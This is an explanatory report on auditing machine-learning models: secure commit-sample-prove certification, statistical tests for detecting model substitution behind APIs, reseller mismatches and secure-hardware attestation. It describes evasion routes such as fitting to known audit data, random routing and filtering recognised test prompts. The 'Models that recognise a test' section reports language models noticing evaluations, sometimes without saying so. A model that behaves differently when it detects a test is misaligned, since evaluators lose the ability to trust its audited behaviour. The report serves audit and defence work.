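A zero-knowledge proof covers only the applications written into its equations, but the auditor wants to know how the lender will treat future applicants. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that a model's results on audit data and on new data can differ widely. One model in their experiments was validly certified as over 99% accurate but was right less than 30% of the time on new cases from the same population. Other models had almost no gap between groups on the audit data and a gap close to the maximum of 1 on other data. A 2025 workshop version, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, had already reported the accuracy figures.

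The cryptography worked in these tests. The commitment was binding, the proofs were correct, and customers would have dealt with exactly the model that passed. The problem was that the provider had seen audit data before it committed to a model. In some tests, seeing a small part of the data was enough to cause this problem.

A proof of correct training doesn't close this gap, because a provider can follow the declared training procedure exactly and still fit the model to questions it knows. Comparing the training data with the audit data isn't reliable either. Standard tests for differences in average and spread did not detect the problem, and Luck and colleagues think other statistical tests are unlikely to do better.

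The evidence is strongest for decision trees, where a mathematical proof supports the experiments. The tests on neural networks are preliminary, and the one on employment records showed a much smaller difference. The study shows what a provider could do, but not whether any provider has done it.

### What a secure audit has to guarantee

Luck and colleagues distinguish the test that the auditor runs from the property it cares about. For a model h and an audit set S:

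f(h, S) = 1 if h reaches the pass mark on S

F(h) = 1 if h meets the standard across the whole population

A proof about a fixed audit set establishes only the first equation. Their definition of a secure audit also covers the second. It has four requirements:

1. Completeness: a provider whose model meets the standard passes, except with a small probability.
2. Binding: the provider cannot change its model after committing to it.
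3. Zero knowledge: the auditor learns nothing about the model except that it meets the standard.
4. Relaxed knowledge soundness: a provider whose model clearly misses the standard fails with high probability, whatever the provider does.

The new requirement is called relaxed knowledge soundness. It is "relaxed" because an auditor cannot reliably distinguish an error rate of 5.0% from one of 5.1% with a sample of practical size. The definition therefore adds a second, looser standard and guarantees only that a model that falls short of it will almost always fail the audit. "Knowledge" means that the provider must have a suitable model, in the sense that anyone able to run and rewind the provider's program could recover the model from it.

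### Commit, sample, prove

The protocol that Luck and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. The lender finishes its model and publishes a commitment to it.
2. The auditor draws fresh cases at random from the population the lender serves, and sends them to the lender.
3. The lender proves in zero knowledge that the committed model reaches the pass mark on these cases.

They prove that this protocol meets their definition with any commitment scheme and any zero-knowledge proof system that have the standard security properties. The designer only has to show that the test on the sample is rarely wrong about a model that was fixed before the sample was drawn. The chance that a bad model passes is then at most the error rate of that test plus the very small chance that a false proof succeeds.

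In the argument, we imagine rewinding the provider's program to the moment after the commitment and giving it a new random sample. If the two runs reveal different models, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding rules out. If they reveal the same model, that model has passed on a sample drawn after the provider committed to it, which a bad model rarely does.

### Why the order matters

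Suppose the sample is large enough that any given bad model has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing by luck. This limit applies when the lender must choose its model before seeing the sample. If the lender sees the sample first, it can look for a bad model that happens to do well on it. With 1,000 bad models to choose from, the separate chances can add up to 1, so the auditor has no guarantee. A very flexible model can pass without luck, because it can match every case in the sample and still behave differently everywhere else.

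The auditor could allow for this search by taking a larger sample, as in Yan and Zhang's limit for random sampling, but that is impractical for very flexible classes. If the lender commits first, the auditor has to allow for only one model, even though it doesn't know which one.

The auditor must also use data that the lender has not seen. If the auditor waits for the commitment and then picks 10,000 cases from a public file of 50,000, it gets a sound estimate for the file. But the estimate may not hold for other cases, because the lender may have fitted its model to all 50,000. The candidate set in the 2026 protocol of Godinot and colleagues has the same limitation, because the provider sees every candidate before it fixes its answers. Luck and colleagues conclude that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses known public test data, or reuses test data after the provider has learned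 much of it.

### How many cases the auditor needs

In an accuracy audit, the provider passes if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ, where t is the highest error rate the standard allows and δ is a margin for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of failing a model whose true error rate is at most t is no more than 2·exp(−2nδ²), where n is the number of cases. The same bound applies to the probability of passing a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ.

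With 10,000 cases and a margin of 0.02, the exponent is −2 × 10,000 × 0.0004, or −8. With 40,000 cases and a margin of 0.01, it is also −8. In both cases the limit is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.0007, which is below 0.001. For a standard that allows 5% errors, the two audits compare as follows:

| Fresh cases | Margin | Pass mark on the sample | A model passes almost always if its true error rate is | A model fails almost always if its true error rate is |
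|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 7% | At most 5% | Above 9% |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 6% | At most 5% | Above 7% |

A model between the two limits may pass or fail. In the smaller audit, a model with a true error rate of 7% has a roughly even chance of passing. An auditor that wants to rule out error rates above 5% can lower the pass mark to 3%, but then only models with an error rate of 1% or less are almost sure to pass. The auditor can instead use a larger sample, but producing the proof typically takes more work as the number of cases grows.

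Fairness audits need wider margins because both groups' approval rates contain sampling error. Luck and colleagues set the pass mark for the demographic parity gap at t + 2δ and guarantee a true gap of at most t + 4δ. The chance of each kind of mistake is at most 4·exp(−2nδ²), where n is now the number of cases from the smaller group.

By this formula, with a tolerance of 0.05 and the earlier audit's 3,506 people per group, the auditor must set the pass mark at 0.10 to pass an honest lender at least 95% of the time. The auditor can then rule out only gaps above 0.15. To rule out gaps above 0.10 and keep both error rates below 0.001, the auditor needs 26,541 people per group and a pass mark of 0.075.

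### Plugging in an existing accuracy proof

Luck and colleagues compared nine published certification schemes with their definition and found that six were at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six papers do not specify when the provider first sees the test data, but suggest using public datasets.

| Scheme | What it certifies | Vulnerable? | Reason or possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | Accuracy of decision trees | With public test data | Draw fresh data after the commitment |
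| zkCNN | Accuracy of image networks | With public test data | Draw fresh data after the commitment |
| ezDPS | Accuracy of several classical methods | With public test data | Draw fresh data after the commitment |
| Confidential-PROFITT | Fairness of decision trees | Yes | Use the auditor's data, but this needs further analysis |
| P2NIA | Fairness between groups | Yes | The provider supplies both the data and the answers |
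| Confidential-DPproof | Private training | Yes | No complete repair yet |
| Kang and colleagues (2022) | Accuracy of neural networks | No | The provider commits before it sees the test data |
| OATH | Fairness between groups | No | The auditor can fall back on customers' real queries |
| FairProof | Fairness of individual decisions | No | Each customer receives a separate certificate |

The fix can be simple. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the provider commits to a decision tree, then proves that a batch of predictions came from it and what share of them match the true labels. A dishonest provider can't get a false accuracy figure accepted for a given dataset, but the scheme does not specify how the auditor chooses that dataset.

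In the repaired protocol, the lender commits to its tree before the auditor draws 10,000 fresh cases with known outcomes. The lender then uses the same proof as before to show that the tree is wrong on at most 700 of them. The proof used to cover only one dataset, but it now supports the claim that the tree's error rate across the population is at most 9%. A tree with a higher rate would have had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing.

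Kang and colleagues had already used the right order. In their design, the provider commits to its model and the client commits to its test data before the client reveals the data. Both sides also deposit money, and the provider forfeits its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy. The design lacks only the sampling calculation that extends the result from the test data to the population.

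Confidential-PROFITT is harder to adapt. It checks fairness along the paths that the provider's own training data take through the tree, and assumes that the provider commits to these data honestly. An auditor could supply fresh data instead, but the scheme also checks fairness at points inside the tree, and nobody has yet shown that those results carry over from a sample to the population.

### Why certificates of private training are harder to mend

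Some certificates concern the people in the training data rather than the model's decisions. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would be almost the same without any one person's record. Developers usually achieve it by adding a measured amount of random noise at each training step. Confidential-DPproof lets a provider prove, without revealing the model or the data, that it followed this procedure.

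Drawing fresh questions does not fix this scheme, because the scheme has no audit questions. The certificate is about the training, and the provider has to choose the training data. The auditor cannot substitute its own data, since the guarantee is meant to protect the people whose records the provider used. The amount of noise is also correct only under certain assumptions about those records, and the auditor cannot check the assumptions because the records are secret.

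The auditor could instead test the finished model to try to work out whether particular people's records were in the training data. Such tests often take a lot of computation, and they depend on assumptions about the data that are hard to verify.

Luck and colleagues suggest that trusted parties could vouch for the records. For example, each person could sign their own record with a separate cryptographic key, and the provider could prove that every record carries a valid signature from one individual. They leave open how to do this efficiently and whether it would stop every form of manipulation. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes a different kind of certificate, assumes that the training data are authenticated and that the provider can't invent or replace them. A regulator using such a scheme would need someone to authenticate the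 data.

### Why flexible models stop being an obstacle

The commit-sample-prove protocol works for a model of any flexibility because the commitment prevents the lender from switching models after the audit, without revealing the model to the auditor. Godinot and colleagues proved that a limited set of queries guarantees almost nothing about a very flexible model, but their theorem assumes that the lender can make that switch.

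The auditor therefore only has to estimate the gap of one fixed model, and plain random sampling is enough for that. With 7,012 queries, the auditor can estimate the committed model's gap to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whereas the same number of queries left a completely flexible lender with a diameter of 1.986. The auditor doesn't need to know the hypothesis class or choose revealing questions.

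This holds only if the lender also proves that its later decisions come from the committed model, for example through OATH's random checks. Otherwise the theorem applies again.

### Keeping the questions fresh

The lender sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor can't reuse them to certify the lender's next model. An auditor that certifies a new version every three months with the smaller accuracy audit needs 40,000 fresh cases a year, all with known outcomes. A demographic parity audit also needs fresh applications, but not their outcomes.

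Luck and colleagues name two alternatives to collecting new data regularly. The two sides could use secure multiparty computation, which calculates a joint result without revealing either side's inputs, to keep the questions hidden during the audit. The auditor could then reuse the questions for longer, but the method adds computation. The auditor could also check decisions about real customers continuously. This provides a steady supply of new cases, but some of the decisions will already have affected people by the time the auditor finds a problem.

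A lender that fails may also commit to another model and try again. Each attempt needs new questions, and even then more attempts raise the chance that a bad model passes. If every bad model has a 0.07% chance of passing, a lender that submits 100 of them has about a 6.5% chance that at least one passes. The auditor can limit the number of attempts or increase the sample. With 16,000 cases instead of 10,000 and the same margin of 0.02, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 0.06%.

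### Models that recognise a test

A commitment fixes a model's weights, but the same weights can produce different behaviour on questions that look like a test. The proof would still be valid, but the result would hold only for questions like the ones the auditor drew. Recent system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests and risks, show that language models often recognise tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of this in the model's written reasoning in 41.1% or 50.6% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Written reasoning may also miss some cases, since Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of tests and did not always express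 it. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested.

Fresh questions should therefore also resemble ordinary use. For the lender, the auditor can draw applications in the same format as those of real customers. For language models, OpenAI rebuilt 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks and used another model to simulate the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it recognized a test in 9.6% of the rebuilt tasks. The rate in the original sessions, which came from several models, was 0.76%. A judge model asked to pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated sessions chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

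## Measurements of live services: whether the deployed model is the audited one

If a provider offers neither a commitment nor a proof, outsiders can look for a switch by comparing answers. The lender's model always makes the same decision on the same application, so a single changed decision shows that the model has changed. A language model normally picks each word at random from several likely ones, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The auditor therefore has to compare how often each answer appears.

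The comparison needs a trusted reference. If the weights are public, the auditor can run the model on its own computers. For a closed model, the reference can be the developer's official API or the answers the service gave during the audit. Comparing the service's current answers with those from the audit can reveal that the provider has since switched models, but only if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor.

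### A two-sample test, step by step

Statisticians use a two-sample test to decide whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, adapted one to language models:

1. The auditor sends each prompt several times to the reference model and to the service, with the same settings.
2. It takes every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both contain the same word, word fragment or character.
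3. It calculates the distance between the two sources:

distance = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two service answers) − 2 × (average matches between one answer from each)

4. It shuffles all the answers, divides them into two new groups and recalculates the distance, many times over. The share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original one is the p-value.
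5. It flags the service if the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%.

If both sources use the same model, answers from different sources match about as often as answers from the same source, so the distance is close to zero. The limit in step 5 is also the maximum false alarm rate, because an identical model produces a p-value below 5% at most 5% of the time.

For example, suppose the auditor asks for three words to complete the sentence "The bank …" and collects four answers from each source.

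| Reference model | Service |
|---|---|
| approved the loan | refused a loan |
| approved the loan | refused the request |
| approved a loan | refused a request |
| refused the loan | approved a request |

On average, two reference answers match in 2 positions, two service answers in 1.5, and a reference answer and a service answer in 1. The distance is 2 + 1.5 − 2 × 1, or 1.5. There are 35 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four. Three of them, including the original division, give a distance of 1.5, and none gives a larger one, so the p-value is 3/35, or 8.6%. This is above the 5% limit, so the auditor can't flag the service without collecting more answers, even though the two columns look quite different.

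### Commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each with a fragment of a Wikipedia article to continue, and about ten answers per prompt. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed and watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It did much worse at distinguishing a model stored with 16 bits per weight from the same model stored with 32.

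The researchers then bought answers from 31 commercial endpoints, each being one model offered by one company. Nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The researchers set the false alarm rate at 1% and repeated each test ten times. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 16-bit and the 32-bit version of Meta's model in at least half of the repeats. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, whereas sampling error alone would be expected to produce less than one flag. Each audit cost under a dollar.

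Perplexity, an AI search company, failed the test on every model it offered. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers were also less varied than those of the reference model, so a different randomness setting might explain the result without any change to the weights. Together AI passed every test, although it had disclosed that it compressed its models. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as the paper acknowledges.

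### Small changes, random routing and recognised prompts

None of the 31 endpoints was known to be evading the test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined what a provider could do if it tried to evade testing.

A provider could deploy a model that differs only slightly from the audited one. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16, which halves the memory the weights need. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks also showed little difference. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

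The two-sample test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time in these experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, who found the test strong at detecting 8-bit compression with similar prompts and answers of the same length.

A provider can also route requests at random between the advertised model and a cheaper one. When the substitute answered 20% of requests, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. Detection is this weak because the distance is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of answers. At 20%, the distance is 4% of what it would be if the substitute answered every request, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same chance of detection, or 6,250 instead of 250.

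Collecting more answers doesn't help if the provider recognises the prompts, for example by comparing them with a list of known test questions. Sending the same prompt ten times also makes an audit easier to spot.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a test, developed by Zhu and colleagues, in which the auditor sends each prompt to the service only once. The auditor then generates about 100 answers with its own copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them by the probabilities the copy assigns to them. If the service runs the same model, its ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The prompts could be ordinary customer questions, but the auditor needs the model's weights.

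Asking a model to identify itself is much less reliable. In tests by Cai and colleagues, models' answers often correctly identified their family or developer, but not their size or whether they had been compressed. Many of these checks also gave wrong results when a hidden instruction told the model to claim to be Meta's Llama.

### Monitoring a service after the audit

A provider can switch models at any time, so the auditor has to repeat the test. A yearly audit with a 5% false alarm rate rarely flags an unchanged service, but an hourly test with the same rate would flag it about 438 times a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a test that is inexpensive to run and has a strict threshold for raising an alarm.

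*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that requests a single token. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of its top candidates for that token and carry much more information than the token itself. The method sends the prompt "x" repeatedly and compares the average log probabilities from two periods. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the test of Gao and colleagues.

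One study monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, it compared each set of 24 hourly answers with the previous 24, and reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three were in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same.

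The real false alarm rate is unknown because no company confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect small changes to a model from its output words alone. With randomness switched off, a model normally gives the same first word every time. But for a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied for most likely, and the answer varies from one request to the next. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then always gives the same word.

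The auditor finds these "border inputs" by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those whose answers vary. It then records 50 answers to each as a reference. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, and the auditor raises an alarm whenever one of them is missing from a new sample. Three new answers from an unchanged model will all be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³, a false alarm rate of 25%. With ten new answers, the rate falls to 0.2%.

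In their live study, the researchers instead combined three answers to each of five prompts and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, where the company reported redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who hadn't read the changelog could have mistaken this for secret substitution.

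*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The auditor uses five simple prompts, each asking the model to choose an item from a list, such as a number, a letter or a colour. Models tend to pick some items more often than others, and these preferences differ even between models from the same developer. The auditor collects 50 answers to each prompt, or 250 in all, and compares their frequencies with those in a stored reference of 5,000 answers from a trusted source.

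The researchers tried every pairing of 16 models, with one model advertised and another supplying the answers. For four advertised models that they examined more closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, at a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Auditing one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

The test combines the p-values from the five prompts so that a single very small one counts heavily. If one prompt gives 0.0001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.0005. A relay could therefore recognise four of the prompts and still fail on the fifth, but it would pass if it recognised all five.

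Miao and colleagues also estimated what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 answers and 3 with 1,000. They assumed that the relay uses the same split for every prompt, so the estimate applies to ordinary customers only if the relay treats them and the auditor alike. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents by comparing how often two services choose each of the available tools.

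| Test | Requests per check | False alarm rate | Main weaknesses, apart from recognised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing longer answers | 250 | Set by the auditor, usually 1% or 5% | Random routing and light compression |
| Log probabilities | 24, sent hourly | Unknown on live services | Most services don't return them |
| Border inputs | 15 | Unknown on live services | Some services have no usable prompts or hide the first words the model produces |
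| Choices from a list | 250 | 5% (nominal) | Changes in settings can look like a new model |

A provider that recognises the prompts can defeat every test in the table. The prompt "x" and a request to pick a number are easy to filter, although each test can use other prompts. Chauvin and colleagues argued in a 2025 study that treating test prompts differently could create inconsistencies elsewhere and would damage a provider's reputation if someone discovered it. Providers can also make cheap monitoring harder without recognising the auditor. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there.

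### Resellers that advertise one model and appear to serve another

Some of the clearest evidence of substitution comes from unofficial resellers, which sell access to closed models in places where the developers don't, often at a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Only one had a valid corporate registration.

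The researchers tested eight models from each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial on six endpoints the researchers set up themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. At the 3% rate, less than one of the 11 mismatches would be a false alarm, although the trial covered only three kinds of substitution.

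Some of the mismatches would have saved the reseller money. Two endpoints sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. But four of the 11 pointed to a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch doesn't establish intent. A reseller that buys from another reseller may itself have received the wrong model.

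A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee the advertised service. LLMmap correctly identified Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause. They did not contact the resellers during the tests, because that might have changed how the endpoints behaved.

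### Honest reasons for changed answers

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, rounding removes each 0.4 and the total stays at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI services process several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip carries out such sums. The result for one customer can therefore depend on how busy the service is.

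Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models. The services' answers never exactly matched those from the local copies. A two-sample test allows for this noise if it affects both samples equally. But if the reference model runs on different chips or software from the service, a sensitive test may wrongly indicate that the service is running a different model.

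Providers' software changes and mistakes can also alter a service's output. The 2026 study by Chauvin and colleagues cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. From outside, these faults looked much like random routing, because only some requests got worse answers. In the log probability study, one endpoint's probabilities stayed the same while the text attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text.

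Different instructions or settings can have a larger effect. Miao and colleagues kept the advertised model but changed its configuration in 26 ways. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower-case letters, made the service fail the test at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable under minor changes, but still failed up to 31% of audits. The test can't distinguish these cases from model substitution, but a reseller that secretly adds instructions is also not providing the service it advertised.

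Compression is harder to classify as honest or dishonest. A provider may compress a model to serve more customers and say so, or sell the compressed version as the original. No test of the model's answers can distinguish these cases, because the difference is in what the provider told its customers.

Even an honest change can make an old audit out of date, but a large distance between two models doesn't mean the audited property changed much. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An alarm is therefore a reason to repeat the audit, but it isn't evidence that the provider would fail it.

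### Checking the model's identity with secure hardware

Secure hardware lets a customer check which program and weights a service uses without judging its answers. Trask and colleagues used an enclave to keep test prompts secret from a model's owner. The same kind of hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Cai and colleagues built a prototype language model service that works as follows:

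1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the machine's memory so that the provider's other software can't read or alter it. A graphics processor with similar protection joins over an encrypted channel.
2. During start-up, the hardware calculates a hash of the core of the operating system, the first program to run and the start-up command. This hash is called the measurement.
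3. The first program checks the disk, which contains the software that runs the model. Since the measurement covers this program, the provider can't remove the check without changing the measurement.
4. The software that runs the model calculates a hash of the weights and confirms that it is the expected one.
5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement. The signature shows that the report came from genuine hardware.

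The signature covers the measurement, so the link to the audited model depends on what the measured software does. To let customers check this link, the auditor publishes the hash of the weights it audited. A customer first checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then calculates the measurement from the published source code and compares it with the one in the report. The customer, or an expert the customer trusts, must also confirm that this code accepts only weights with the audited hash. The software has to be public for this, but the weights can stay secret.

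The customer also has to know that the answers come from the attested machine. Otherwise, the provider could show a genuine report from one computer and answer from another. The protected machine therefore creates its own encryption key, and the report has to be tied to that key. The customer's connection then ends inside the protected machine, where the provider can't intercept it. Few loan applicants would check this by hand, but an app or browser could do it automatically.

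These checks avoid several problems of statistical tests. Rounding noise doesn't affect the hash of the weights, but even light compression changes it. Customers who check every connection can also detect random routing, because a substitute outside the protected machine can't use the machine's key. However, each software update produces a new measurement, and someone has to review the new code before customers can rely on it.

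An auditor could also run the audit inside the protected machine, as in the pilot by Trask and colleagues. A signed result could then identify both the questions and the model. For the result to apply to ordinary customers, the provider would also have to attest that its public service uses weights with the same hash. Even then, the model could detect the test and behave differently.

### What secure hardware costs and whom it requires people to trust

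Cai and colleagues measured the cost on Llama 3 8B, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

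The results with 64 simultaneous requests are closer to normal use, since commercial services handle many customers at once. A 3% loss of speed is small compared with the time needed for a cryptographic proof, which in Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. But the measurements used a small model on a single chip, so they don't show how much protection would slow down a model spread over many chips.

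Attestation has less overhead than a proof of inference but requires trust in more parties. A proof of inference relies on mathematical assumptions that any cryptographer can examine, whereas an attestation relies on the manufacturer to design the chip correctly and keep its signing keys secret. Anyone who extracted a key could sign a false report that looked genuine. The customer also depends on whoever reviewed the software, because a measurement identifies a program without showing that it is free of flaws. Godinot and colleagues argue that the need to trust the manufacturer, along with the physical requirements, limits the use of secure hardware in many regulatory settings.

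Other industries already accept this trade-off. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing, their term for such protected environments, helps build nearly half of the transaction blocks on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. An AI provider could combine the two approaches by attesting every answer and proving a small random sample, much as OATH checks a sample of a lender's decisions. The attestations would cover all customers with little overhead, and the proofs could expose a provider that had found a way around the hardware.

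Like cryptographic proofs, secure hardware needs the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues consider this the main obstacle, because a provider has to install suitable chips, run software that outsiders can inspect and agree to publish attestations. Without that cooperation, customers have to rely on statistical tests.
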